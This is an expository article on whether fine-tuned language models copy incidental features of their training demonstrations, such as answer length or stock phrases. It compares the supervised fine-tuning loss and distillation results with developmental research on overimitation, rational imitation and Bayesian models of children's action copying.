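# Do fine-tuned language models copy incidental features of their demonstrations?

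## What counts as copying an incidental feature

*Social Learning in the Real-World* (Whiten, Allan and colleagues, 2016) defines overimitation, a term from developmental psychology, as copying "even visibly, causally unnecessary actions". For example, a child watches an adult tap the top of a puzzle box and then open it to take out a prize. The child then taps the top too, although the tapping clearly does nothing. Most of the adults observed in the study also overimitated.

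Language models can do something that looks similar. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the AllSpark Team (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on answers by a stronger model, Kimi-K3, to questions about long documents. After training, the weaker model's typical answer grew from 856 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to 1,128, close to Kimi-K3's 1,195. Its score on CL-bench, a test of the same kind of question, rose from 13.7% to 19.7%, while Kimi-K3 scores 27.0%. The weaker model therefore closed about 80% of the gap in length and 45% of the gap in score.

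The two cases may not be alike. Tapping has no effect on the lock, but a longer answer might raise the score, because CL-bench passes an answer only if it meets every item on a checklist, and a longer answer has more room to cover them all.

A *demonstration* is an example of how to do a task, such as an adult opening a box or a prompt paired with a response in a training set. The *teacher* produces the demonstration and the *student* learns from it. An *incidental feature* is any property of the demonstration that could be removed or changed without making the task less well done. Whether a feature is incidental depends on the task. A cheerful greeting is incidental to doing arithmetic but not to sounding friendly.

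*Overimitation* is narrower than copying incidental features, because it covers only actions that the learner could see are unnecessary. Often the learner cannot tell which actions are unnecessary. A mechanism's *causal opacity* is how hard it is to see which steps produce the result. When opacity is high, copying everything may be a good policy.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, as the AllSpark Team did. In on-policy distillation, a variant, the student writes its own responses and training pulls its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The student can still drift away from its teacher. In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026), some students' responses grew to between 28,000 and 30,000 tokens, while their teachers used 12,000 to 13,000 on the same prompts. It is hard to call this side effect on length copying.

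### The fine-tuning loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It gets this ability from pretraining on a very large body of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of demonstrations. For each one, the trainer feeds in the prompt and the response and adjusts the model's weights so that the response becomes more probable, token by token. The number that training pushes down is the loss. For one demonstration it is, in the form that Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *ProFit*,

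L(θ) = −∑ₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y_before_t)

Here θ is the model's weights, x is the prompt, yₜ is the response token at position t, and y_before_t is all the response tokens before it. The trainer averages this over all the demonstrations.

The sum runs over the response only, so the model does not learn to write prompts. During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens rather than its own, so it never produces a whole response and finds out whether it worked. Nothing in the formula corresponds to the prize that the child at the puzzle box gets or fails to get.

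Suppose the prompt asks how many legs three spiders have, and the response in the training set is "Great question! The answer is 24." The probabilities below are invented, but they are plausible for a model that can already do the arithmetic and does not usually praise the question. The last column shows how strongly training pushes up each token's raw score.

| Token | Probability before training | Share of the loss, −log p | Push, 1 − p |
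|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| question | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| ! | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| The | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| answer | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The stock phrase and the correct answer enter the loss in the same way, as one logarithm per token, with no term for how much each token matters. A token's contribution depends only on the probability the model gave it, and less probable tokens contribute more. In this example, the greeting makes up about 65% of the loss and the number 24 less than 2%. If the model had not known the answer and had given "24" a probability of 0.02, training would have pushed up the probability of "24" as strongly as that of "Great".

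Real training data seem to behave somewhat like the example. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro sort the tokens of reference answers into core ones, which carry the reasoning, and trivial ones, which a writer could swap for others. They then measured how probable each token was for Qwen3-4B-Base. Core tokens clustered at high probabilities, while trivial tokens dominated the low end, where the pushes are largest. When they left improbable tokens out of the loss, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 52.3% across five benchmarks, against 41.4% with the ordinary loss. The same change raised Llama-3.1-8B's average only from 26.7% to 27.0%. So fitting the improbable tokens can lower a model's accuracy a good deal or hardly at all.

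Improbability is only a rough guide to whether a token is trivial, though. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, discuss a response that begins "The answer is, umm essentially" and ends in a digit. Ordinary fine-tuning gives the "umm" the same weight as the digit. But a rule based on probability alone also goes wrong, since "essentially" may be improbable only because "basically" would have done as well. Their method compares each token's rank with the rank expected given the model's uncertainty at that point. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) takes the blunter approach of adding a second stage of training to refine the final answer.

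There is still a good argument for the ordinary loss. *VCORE* (2025) proposes another reweighting, but acknowledges that equal weights are the natural default because they give an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the full population of demonstrations. Equal weights suit a trainer who wants the model to write as the teacher does, greeting included, but they cause trouble when the trainer wants it to learn only the arithmetic.

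The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. If three in ten demonstrations open with "Great question!" and nothing in the prompts predicts which ones, a student that fits the data perfectly will open with it about 30% of the time on prompts like those in the training set. The formula doesn't determine how often the student will do so on other prompts.

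*LoRA* is a form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix and learns only a small correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and the dimension they share, called the rank, limits how much can change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

A *system prompt* is standing instructions that come before a conversation, in training or in use. One task in CL-bench has a system prompt that tells the model to play a grumpy neighbour called Mervin, who helps with installing a doorbell and brushes off personal questions. A system prompt is also an obvious place to put *teacher framing*, which is any information the learner gets about the demonstrator's knowledge, purpose or authority.

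### Three questions and their controls

"The student copied the feature" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

**Does the student reproduce the feature in the setting it trained on?** The control is the same model, run on the same prompts before fine-tuning. Besides answer length, the AllSpark Team measured how many tokens each model used to reason before answering. The student of GLM-5.2 typically used 2,936 tokens, close to its teacher's 2,821, but the model already used 3,026 before fine-tuning, so this match is not evidence of copying. The student of Qwen3.8-2.4T went up to 7,626 tokens, close to its teacher's 7,850, and that match must come from training. Both students trained on the same questions, so the difference between them comes from the teachers' responses and not from the subject matter.

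**Does the feature spread to other settings?** To test this, the experimenter has to measure the feature itself on a task that the demonstrations did not cover. The AllSpark Team trained its students only on questions about documents but also ran them on quite different benchmarks. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the untrained model scored 57.7, the student of Qwen3.8-2.4T scored 71.7 and the student of GLM-5.2 scored 55.7. Evidently something in the teachers' responses had effects well beyond documents. But these scores don't show whether a student also carried its teacher's answer length or reasoning length over to the new tasks.

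**Does the feature persist when the learner has evidence that it is useless?** Such evidence might be demonstrations that succeed without the feature, a penalty for showing it, or a plain statement in the prompt. To check that the feature is useless, one can remove it from the demonstrations, leave everything else unchanged, and train a second student on them. The feature was incidental if the second student does the task as well as the first, but if it does worse, the feature was useful and the first student was right to copy it. For Kimi-K3's answer length, this would mean shortening the answers without losing any content, training another student on them, and comparing the scores. Without that test, length is only a plausible candidate for an incidental feature.

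Strictly speaking, "overimitation" refers only to persistence. A model that says "Great question!" after training on examples that all began that way has reproduced an incidental feature, but those examples contained no evidence against the phrase. The children in the puzzle-box studies could plainly see evidence against the actions they copied.

### Who has compared models with imitating children

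In their survey *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024) call next-token prediction "arguably a form of imitative learning". They borrow the psychologist Michael Tomasello's distinction between *emulation*, which they use to mean reproducing a demonstrator's actions and outcomes, and *true imitation*, which also involves modeling the intent behind them. They suggest that training on text may amount only to emulation.

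The fullest comparison is in an older paper, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. In it, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argued that language models are cultural technologies, like writing or libraries, rather than agents, and described them as "efficient and powerful imitation engines". They distinguish learning that accurately passes on what others know, whether or not it is true, from learning that checks beliefs against the world. Overimitation is their example of the two conflicting in people, since a child who copies every detail reproduces the demonstration more faithfully but understands less about cause and effect. They say language models learn only in the first way, because nothing in their training objective serves the search for truth.

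In one test, people and models chose which of several objects to use for a task. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could pick a ruler (which goes with compasses but doesn't help), a teapot (which has a round base to trace) or a stove. Across such problems, 42 children aged 3 to 7 chose the useful object 85.2% of the time, adults 95.7%, GPT-4 75.9%, and an older model, text-davinci-003, 8.9%. When asked only which object goes best with a compass, GPT-4 did about as well as people.

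The preprint, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), had no results for GPT-4 and described the models as "much less capable than both adults and children" at finding new uses for things. The published version added GPT-4, which scored within ten points of the children, and dropped the "much". Those scores don't show what current models can do. The remark about the training objective still applies to supervised fine-tuning, whose loss has no term for whether a response is true or a step is useful. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes, and the paper notes that some systems of that kind come closer to truth-seeking.

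Yiu and colleagues also did not test overimitation in models. They wrote only that it would be interesting to see whether large models, like children, often discard a demonstrator's mistakes and failed attempts.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, have since run a similar test on prompted models, without fine-tuning. A newcomer joins a debate among AI agents who all obey a hidden rule, such as including a smiley, and who answer "No response." to anyone who breaks it. Individual agents also have quirks that nobody enforces. The newcomer picked up the quirks along with the rule, and the setups that followed the rule best also copied the most quirks. The experimenters then made copying a disadvantage by capping replies at 200 words, telling the newcomer about the cap, and giving the other agents quirks such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and rule-following both fell,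 by more than half with the strongest model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that models keep copying when it is penalized, whereas children copy less.

That may be right, but they infer the continued copying largely from the fall in scores, which is indirect evidence. In one setup, they also instruct the model to edit its message to fit the patterns in the other agents' transcripts, so a model that copies quirks there is following instructions. Models copied fewer quirks in setups that took into account which messages the group had refused, but they still copied many.

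Nobody appears to have tested a fine-tuned model with the design used on children, in which the demonstration includes a visibly useless step and the demonstrator's apparent knowledge varies. Any comparison between children and models therefore has to rely on separate experiments that were run for other reasons.

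## What children copy when they can see that a step is useless

### The clear box and the opaque box

Research on overimitation began with an experiment that was mainly about chimpanzees. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) tested whether learners copy more of a demonstration when they can't see how a mechanism works. They built two puzzle boxes, identical except that one was transparent and the other opaque. Each box had a hole in the top, behind a bolt, and another in the front, behind a small door. The front hole led to a tube with a reward at the bottom, but a barrier under the top hole kept any tool from reaching the tube.

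The demonstrator started at the top of the box, where she hit the bolt three times, took it out and pushed a metal rod into the hole until it struck the barrier. She then opened the door, put the rod into the front hole and pulled out the reward. Everything she did to the top was useless, but learners could see the rod hit the barrier only in the clear box, not in the opaque one. Each learner watched three demonstrations before the first attempt and one more before each of the next two, then repeated the procedure with the other box.

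The learners were 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four from Scottish nurseries. Horner and Whiten counted how many of each learner's rod insertions went into the useless top hole. These are the median shares:

| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees who had the opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees who had the clear box first | 8% | 0% |
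| Children who had the opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children who had the clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless insertions when they couldn't see inside, and almost stopped when they could. Those that began with the clear box apparently remembered what they had seen and mostly ignored the top of the opaque box too. The children copied at about the same rate whether or not they could see inside. They even matched how the demonstrator took the bolt out, pushing or dragging it as she had.

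In a pilot study, children told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying, and they were eager to show her how well they could do it. So in the main experiment she told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the sticker out, then left the room during each attempt. The chimpanzees were not left alone. If an audience were the main reason for copying, the children should have copied less than the chimpanzees, but they copied more. Each group had only six chimpanzees, but *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review, still found no evidence that apes copy visibly irrelevant actions.

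*‘Over-imitation’*, a 2019 review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, restricts the term to copying "perceivably causally unnecessary actions". Under this definition, only the clear box tests overimitation. The definition also excludes copying actions that work but are clumsy, such as switching on a lamp with one's head.

### Training, a false ending and a warning

The children in Scotland might have copied the useless steps only because nobody had told them not to. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), who coined the word "overimitation", aimed to rule this out in *The hidden structure of overimitation*.

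In Experiment 1A, an experimenter first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. He took toy dinosaurs out of familiar transparent containers and added pointless actions, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He then asked the children which actions he had needed to do and which were "silly". He praised correct answers and corrected wrong ones, sometimes by opening the container again without the feather. By the end, the children had practised on eight containers and had plenty of evidence that this adult did unnecessary things.

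He then brought in an unfamiliar, largely transparent object with a toy turtle inside. Each child saw two of three such objects, called the Puzzle Box, the Cage and the Dome. The experimenter got the turtle out with a mixture of useful and useless actions. On the Puzzle Box, for instance, he used a wand to remove a red bolt that did nothing. He told the child to get the turtle out however they liked, and left the room.

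The training seems to have done little to prevent copying. Lyons and colleagues compared these children with 62 others of the same age, who had the same training but never saw the experimenter open the objects. Few of those children touched the useless mechanisms. A demonstration multiplied the odds of operating them by 147.0 for the Puzzle Box, 21.9 for the Cage and 5.1 for the Dome. If 5% of children would operate a useless mechanism on their own, an odds ratio of 147.0 would raise that to 89%, and one of 5.1 would raise it to 21%. Children who had done best in the training copied just as much as those who had struggled with it.

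Experiment 1B tested whether the children were just playing along. The experimenter announced that the study was over and handed out a prize. He then pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back for the next child, and asked for help checking. He was in a hurry and left the child unobserved. Copying did not fall significantly on the Cage or the Dome, although the fall on the Dome was close to significant (a test statistic of 3.3, against a threshold of 3.84). On the Puzzle Box it fell sharply, but children still operated the useless mechanism four times as often as those who had never seen a demonstration. Forgetting could explain some of that fall, since each child had seen the object opened only once and had handled others since.

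In Experiment 2A the experimenter told 29 new children to watch carefully because he might do something "silly and extra", like the feather, and to do only what they had to. He repeated the instruction before he left the room. The warned children copied about as often as the unwarned children in Experiment 1A. But each child had either the Puzzle Box or the Dome, so with only about fifteen warned children per object, a moderate effect of the warning could easily have gone undetected.

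Copying stopped in one condition of Experiment 2B. Before they heard the warning, the same 29 children saw an object called the Igloo, which came in two halves. The experimenter did something useless to one half and got the turtle out of the other. His actions were the same for every child, but some children saw the halves joined by a connector and the rest saw a gap between them. The odds of copying the useless action were 5.3 times as high when the halves were connected. When they were apart, children did it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Even young infants seem to expect that one object can't move another without touching it, and Lyons and colleagues argue that the children would not give up this principle just because an adult had done something odd. The result is important for their theory, but the sample was small and the result only just reached significance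 (p = 0.04).

### Which details the children copied

Children can copy a demonstration at several levels of detail. A child who sees an adult pull out the red bolt could learn "remove the bolt" or "use the wand to pull the bolt out from left to right". Lyons and colleagues re-examined their recordings to see which of these the children had learned.

The children usually matched the adult's technique too, in 75% to 94% of cases, but they were more selective when the technique was awkward. The useless action on the Cage was to rotate a metal basket half a turn. The basket had one handle on top, close to the axis, and another on the side, where turning it took much less effort. Some children saw the adult struggle with the top handle. Of those who went on to turn the basket, 78% performed this useless action more efficiently than the adult had, by using the side handle (56%) or gripping the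 wire mesh further out (22%).

Lyons and colleagues conclude that children encode the changes an adult makes to an object (bolt out, basket turned) as necessary, but feel free to choose how to make them. This fits the other findings on technique reasonably well. At Edinburgh Zoo, Whiten and colleagues had a demonstrator either push or drag a useless bolt out of a clear box, and 78 of the 84 onlookers who then removed it used the method they had seen. Neither method was obviously harder, so they had little reason to switch.

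This distinction also matters when comparing children with language models. The fine-tuning loss scores exact wording, but a student model could still learn something more general from it. If the model repeats a useless step in different words, a measure of surface similarity will miss the copying, just as counting top-handle grips would have missed most of the copying on the Cage.

### Why they copy

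Most of the disagreement is about what copiers believe. They might think the useless step does something, know it doesn't but have another reason for doing it, or be unsure and include it just in case.

Lyons and colleagues hold that the children come to believe that the step is useful. On their account, called *automatic causal encoding*, a child who sees an adult deliberately act on an unfamiliar object involuntarily treats the action as a clue to how the object works. The training and the warning fail because the useless step already looks useful by the time the child tries to sort useful steps from silly ones. This account conflicts slightly with the definition of overimitation, in which the step is "perceivably" unnecessary, because a child who could have seen that before watching the adult may no longer see it afterward.

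The Igloo is the best evidence for this account, since a gap between two halves should make no difference to a child who copies for fun or to please someone. Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues found further signs of confusion about causes in 131 children aged nine and ten (*Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, 2021). The children had to hook a small bucket out of a bottle. They copied an adult's useless action more often when the adult did it with the pipe cleaner used to make the hook than with a separate piece of string. They also copied more if they had already tried the task and failed. The comparison of tools isn't quite clean, because the useless action also differed, with the adult making a loop in the pipe cleaner but laying the string around the bottle.

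In a 2011 experiment described by Hoehl and colleagues, Kenward, Karlsson and Persson asked five-year-olds why they were going to perform each action. The children could explain the useful action well, but many said they didn't know why they would do the useless one. Only about 10% gave a causal reason for it, according to *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014). This suggests that the children didn't mistakenly believe the useless action was necessary, but it doesn't rule that out, because young children can't always put what they think into words.

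Marsh and colleagues tested 94 children aged five to eight on five very simple tasks, using objects with no hidden mechanism. The children watched an adult perform useless actions, such as tapping the lid of a box twice before lifting it off, or turning a toy block all the way round before adding it to a tower. The experimenter told the children to reach the goal as quickly as they could, but 62% still copied at least one useless action. Afterwards, the children rated clips of the actions on a five-point scale from sensible to silly. On average, they rated the useless actions between 1.4 and 2.2 points sillier than the useful ones, depending on the task. Children who had copied an action tended to give it a sillier rating than children who had not.

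That last difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). But if Lyons and colleagues were right, copiers should have found the action clearly more sensible than non-copiers did, and there was no sign of this. There are two reasons for caution. In one of the practice tasks, the experimenter asked the children to make the same pattern of beads as she had, which may have suggested that copying was the point of the session. The children were also older than those in the 2007 experiments, and Marsh and colleagues suggest that mistaken beliefs about causes may drive copying before the age of five, and social motives later on.

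#### Pleasing the adult

One social motive is *affiliation*, the wish to be like someone or to be liked by them. It would explain why the children in Marsh and colleagues' study copied an average of 2.9 of the five useless actions when the adult was in the room, but only 1.2 when they saw her on video. It would also explain a 2011 result from Nielsen and Blank, which Hoehl and colleagues describe. Children watched two adults open a container, one with useless actions and one without. One of the adults then left, and the children tended to use the method of the adult who stayed.

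Other findings are harder to explain by affiliation alone. In Marsh and colleagues' study, the older children copied less when the adult made eye contact just before the useless action. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), children copied antisocial and prosocial adults equally, and favoured the prosocial ones only once they knew there was more than one way to do the task.

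The zoo experiment removed nearly all the social reasons for copying. Whiten and colleagues put a transparent puzzle box among the games in a public science area. When a visitor came near, an experimenter dressed as another visitor opened the box, including the useless steps, laughed at the note she found inside, put everything back and walked away. She never spoke to the visitor or appeared to be teaching anyone. Of 100 people who had seen her, 84 performed all or part of the useless sequence, compared with only 18 of 121 people who had not. Adults copied as much as children, and afterwards everyone said they had not realised they were in an experiment.

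Assignment to the two groups was not strictly random, because some visitors meant for the demonstration group reached the box before the experimenter could start, and the researchers counted them as controls. They also recorded only people who managed to get the note out. Neither problem seems likely to produce a gap between 84% and 15%. So people will copy useless steps from a stranger who has already left, which affiliation can't easily explain.

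#### Following a rule

Children might instead conclude that the useless step is part of how the task is supposed to be done, like clinking glasses before a drink. The main evidence comes from experiments in which an adult demonstrates a task with a useless step and a puppet then does the task without it. Children often object. Hoehl and colleagues report that children protest most when the adult has presented the sequence as a conventional activity, and that some call the puppet's way "incorrect". A child who only wanted to get along with the adult would have no reason to correct the puppet. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) interpreted their similar results as evidence that children copy the step because they see it as a norm, rather than because they want to get along with the adult or are confused about what the step causes.

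Norms don't explain the Igloo result very well, though, because a rule about the right way to do things could still apply across a gap. Hoehl and colleagues point out that the children were alone with the Igloo. In several other studies, children did copy actions that could not reach the reward, but the experimenter usually stayed in the room or spoke in terms of rules. Children may need some social pressure to copy an action that cannot physically work.

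Whiten and colleagues doubt that norms explain their own result either. The visitors saw one stranger do something once, and nothing about the scene suggested a custom. But it would be natural to assume that a bolt on a science exhibit is there for a reason.

#### Copying now and sorting it out later

That assumption is close to the explanation that Whiten and colleagues prefer, which they call "copy-all, refine later". A learner can copy a step without believing it is necessary, because people usually have reasons for what they do, the step takes little effort, and the learner can drop it later. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) class this with the causal accounts, because the copier still assumes that every action is somehow relevant. Unlike automatic encoding, this explanation allows for differences between people, such as the 16 of the 100 zoo visitors who copied none of the useless steps.

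There is less evidence that people later drop useless steps than that they copy them in the first place. In *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information* (2022), people opened a puzzle box three times. They performed 46% of the unnecessary actions on their first attempt, 40% on the second and 38% on the third. The decline was real but slow, and the difference between the last two attempts was not significant. The children in Horner and Whiten's study showed no decline over six attempts, but they saw a new demonstration before each one, which may have discouraged them from experimenting. Hoehl and colleagues note that few studies have given people more than a couple of attempts.

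### When children stop copying

Hoehl and colleagues conclude that none of these explanations covers every case, and that overimitation is "contextually flexible" and normally useful. They propose that copying depends on how much the situation directs a child towards solving the problem efficiently and how much pressure there is to do as others do. Children copy nearly everything when the pressure is strong, but tend to leave out steps that could not plausibly help when there is little pressure and a clear practical goal.

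Some evidence suggests that children copy useless steps selectively. In a 2018 study that the review describes, Schleihauf and colleagues showed five-year-olds the efficient solution first, and useless actions fell to zero. When a second adult then added useless steps, the children performed them no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that children copied less when the useless step destroyed or lost something the experimenter valued. Children also leave out actions that the adult marks as accidents. Experimenters have also varied how much the adult seems to know, with less consistent results.

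According to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025), children start copying useless steps between 18 months and three years of age, and the tendency increases into adulthood, whereas immaturity would suggest a decrease. However, Hoehl and colleagues cite a study of the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, in which children aged four to seven hardly copied useless steps at all, although adults did. And in familiar routines such as making a sandwich, five-year-olds copied fewer useless steps than three-year-olds.

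The claim that children can't help copying is therefore too strong, at least as a general rule. Even the false ending used in Experiment 1B has not given consistent results. In a 2015 study, McGuigan and Robertson told children of a similar age that the experiment was over. Most of the children had been copying the useless steps, and they then switched to the efficient method. Hoehl and colleagues call for more research on what children do once they think nobody is testing them.

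## How the teacher's apparent knowledge changes what children copy

A child can sometimes work out why an adult does something odd. The reason may be the adult's situation (her hands were full) or her knowledge (she has used this toy before), and it affects whether the odd step is worth copying. Experimenters have varied both the adult's situation and her knowledge, and some of their findings have held up much better than others.

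### Switching on a lamp with the forehead

In the best-known test, reported in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002), 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some saw her do this with her hands free. The others saw her do it while pretending to be cold and holding a blanket around herself with both hands. When the infants had a turn with the lamp a week later, 69% of those who had seen her hands free tried using their own foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

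This is called *rational imitation*. On this account, infants expect people to use the most efficient means available. A woman who uses her head when her hands are free presumably has a reason, so using her head may be better in some way. If she is clutching a blanket, the reason is obvious, and it does not apply to an infant whose hands are free.

Strictly, this is not overimitation, because the head does switch on the lamp. It comes close, though. According to an earlier conference paper on the experiment, *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001), all 27 infants touched the lamp with their hands at some point. Of the 12 who used their heads, nine had already lit the lamp by hand. They had seen for themselves that the head was unnecessary, and they copied it anyway. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain why the others refrained. Of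 the 11 infants who did not copy the woman with the blanket, six pointed at her, often smiling or giggling. (The conference paper gives the copying rates as 75% and 27%, but its counts of infants fit the published 69% and 21%, or 9 of 13 and 3 of 14.)

In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) found the same difference but explained it without assuming that infants reason about why the woman uses her head. They point out that a woman suddenly wrapping herself in a blanket is a strange sight, which may distract an infant from what she does with her head. They tested 58 infants in four conditions. Results in the two original conditions were much as before, with 71% copying when her hands were free and 29% when they were occupied. In the third, the woman put on the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played with the infant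 while wearing it, kicking a ball because her hands were occupied. If infants reason about constraints, this should have made the constraint more obvious and kept copying low, but 73% copied. In the fourth, her hands were free but two boxes with red smileys stood on the table as a distraction, and 53% copied. That did not differ significantly from either original condition, so the evidence that distraction lowers copying is weaker than the evidence that getting used to the blanket restores it.

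A third explanation is that infants, who put their hands on the table when they lean forward, may find it easier to copy someone who does the same. In the original experiment, only the woman with free hands put hers there. But this doesn't explain why infants copied the woman in the familiar blanket, whose hands were not on the table.

*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) failed to replicate the original result in 63 infants. The head action was copied by 12 of the 26 who had seen the adult's hands and by 17 of the 37 who had not, which is 46% in both cases. With groups of this size, a 48-point gap like the original one would have been hard to miss, but a 20-point gap could have gone unnoticed. Unlike in the original study, the infants had their turn within about half an hour instead of a week later, and the adult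 put on the blanket without saying she was cold or acting cold. Heimann and colleagues suggest that these signs of being cold may matter, but they also cite a study that found rational imitation in 12-month-olds without any words, when the experimenters visibly tied the adult's hands to the table.

Two of the three researchers behind the original account have since revised it. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely concede that the first version was essentially unfalsifiable, because it counted both copying and not copying as signs of rationality. They now emphasize *ostensive cues*, such as eye contact and child-directed speech, which signal that an adult is trying to communicate. On the new account, an infant who notices these cues assumes that the adult is showing something worth learning, even if it looks inefficient. In their experiment, 14-month-olds copied the head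 action when the adult had addressed them, but not when they merely happened to see her do it.

Several laboratories have found the effect of the blanket, but others have not, and its cause is still unsettled, so it would be risky to conclude that one-year-olds work out why an adult chose an odd method.

### A model of which steps to copy

The children at the puzzle boxes were older and had to decide which steps in a sequence mattered. *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011) works out how an ideal learner would decide this after seeing several demonstrations, then tests whether preschoolers do something similar.

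Suppose an adult knocks on a toy (A), stretches it (B) and rolls it (C), and the toy plays music. She then flips (D), stretches and rolls the toy, and it plays again. The learner considers both full sequences and their shorter endings, which gives four candidates: ABC, DBC, BC and C. A hypothesis h is a set of candidates, each of which is enough to produce music. For example, {BC} means that stretching and then rolling is enough, while {ABC, DBC} means that both full sequences work and neither can be shortened.

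By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the demonstrations d is

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) · p(h)

Here p(d | h) is 1 if the hypothesis fits every demonstration and 0 if it conflicts with any of them. The learner therefore uses the demonstrations only to rule out hypotheses, and divides its belief among the rest in proportion to the prior p(h).

The prior has two parameters, π and β. Each candidate a, with |a| actions in it, is a cause with probability

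p_a = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) · e^(−β(|a| − 2)))

The prior for a hypothesis is proportional to the product of p_a for every candidate it includes and 1 − p_a for every candidate it leaves out. When π is below 0.5, the learner expects few ways of producing the effect. When β is above 0, the learner expects longer sequences to be the causes, which amounts to assuming that adults don't take unnecessary actions. The two expectations can conflict. A single short cause, BC, explains both demonstrations, but it implies that the adult took an unnecessary action each time.

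Finally, the learner has to do something. The choice rule is

p(a | d) = ∑ₕ p(a | h) · p(h | d)

where p(a | h) is one divided by the number of candidates in h, for those that belong to it. In effect, the learner picks a hypothesis in proportion to its probability and then performs one of its sequences at random.

The table shows the result with an even prior (π = 0.5, β = 0) and with the values that best fit the children in the first experiment (π = 0.1, β = 1.4).

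| Sequence | p_a, fitted prior | Chance of choosing it, even prior | Chance of choosing it, fitted prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| DBC | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| BC | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

With the fitted prior, the learner is more likely to choose the shortcut BC than any other single sequence, although nobody has demonstrated BC alone. The most probable hypothesis is still {ABC, DBC}, at about 41%, compared with about 22% for {BC}. But a learner who accepts {ABC, DBC} has two sequences to choose from, so that hypothesis's probability is split between them. The chance of performing one or the other of the full sequences is still more than half.

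If the second demonstration had produced no music, it would have ruled out DBC, BC and C. The learner would then choose ABC with certainty, whatever the prior.

### Testing the model with a toy that plays music

In Experiment 1, an experimenter told 81 children aged about three and a half to almost six that she had a new toy and didn't know how to make it go. She tried five sequences of three actions, each twice, and acted surprised or disappointed at the results. In one condition, only the sequence ABC produced music, where each letter stands for an action. In another, music followed ABC, DBC and EBC but not ADC or AEC, which suggests that BC is enough. In the third, she performed the same actions as in the second but music always followed, which suggests that C is enough.

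In Experiment 2, 27 more children saw the same evidence for BC, but from an experimenter who said, "I'm going to show you how it works." She acted as if she had expected each result. The counts below cover the first sequence each child performed.

| Evidence | Experimenter | Full sequence that had worked | BC alone | C alone | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ABC works | Doesn't know | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
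| BC is enough | Doesn't know | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| C is enough | Doesn't know | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| BC is enough | Knows and teaches | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The first three rows are good evidence that children notice which actions go with success over several demonstrations. Some performed shorter sequences than any they had seen, and how much they left out depended on what the demonstrations showed. If children automatically took everything in a successful demonstration to be necessary, they would have performed full sequences in all three conditions. The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.93, but Buchsbaum and colleagues had chosen π and β to fit those choices.

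To predict the effect of a teacher, they added a term for how the demonstrator picks her actions:

p(h | a, e) ∝ p(e | h, a) · p(a | h) · p(h)

Here a is the demonstrated sequence and e is what followed. If the demonstrator is guessing, p(a | h) is the same for every sequence and drops out. A helpful teacher instead tends to choose demonstrations that will lead the learner to the truth, so her p(a | h) is proportional to the probability that the learner would assign to h after seeing a and e. If BC were enough, such a teacher would have little reason to put another action before it every time, so her doing so is evidence that the sequence needs three actions.

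As predicted, seven children took the shortcut when the experimenter didn't know how the toy worked, and none did when she was teaching. Among children who used either the shortcut or the full sequence, the difference between the two groups was significant (p < 0.01). With the same values of π and β as before, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the children's choices. This is a fairer test than the first, although the model had only a few proportions to predict.

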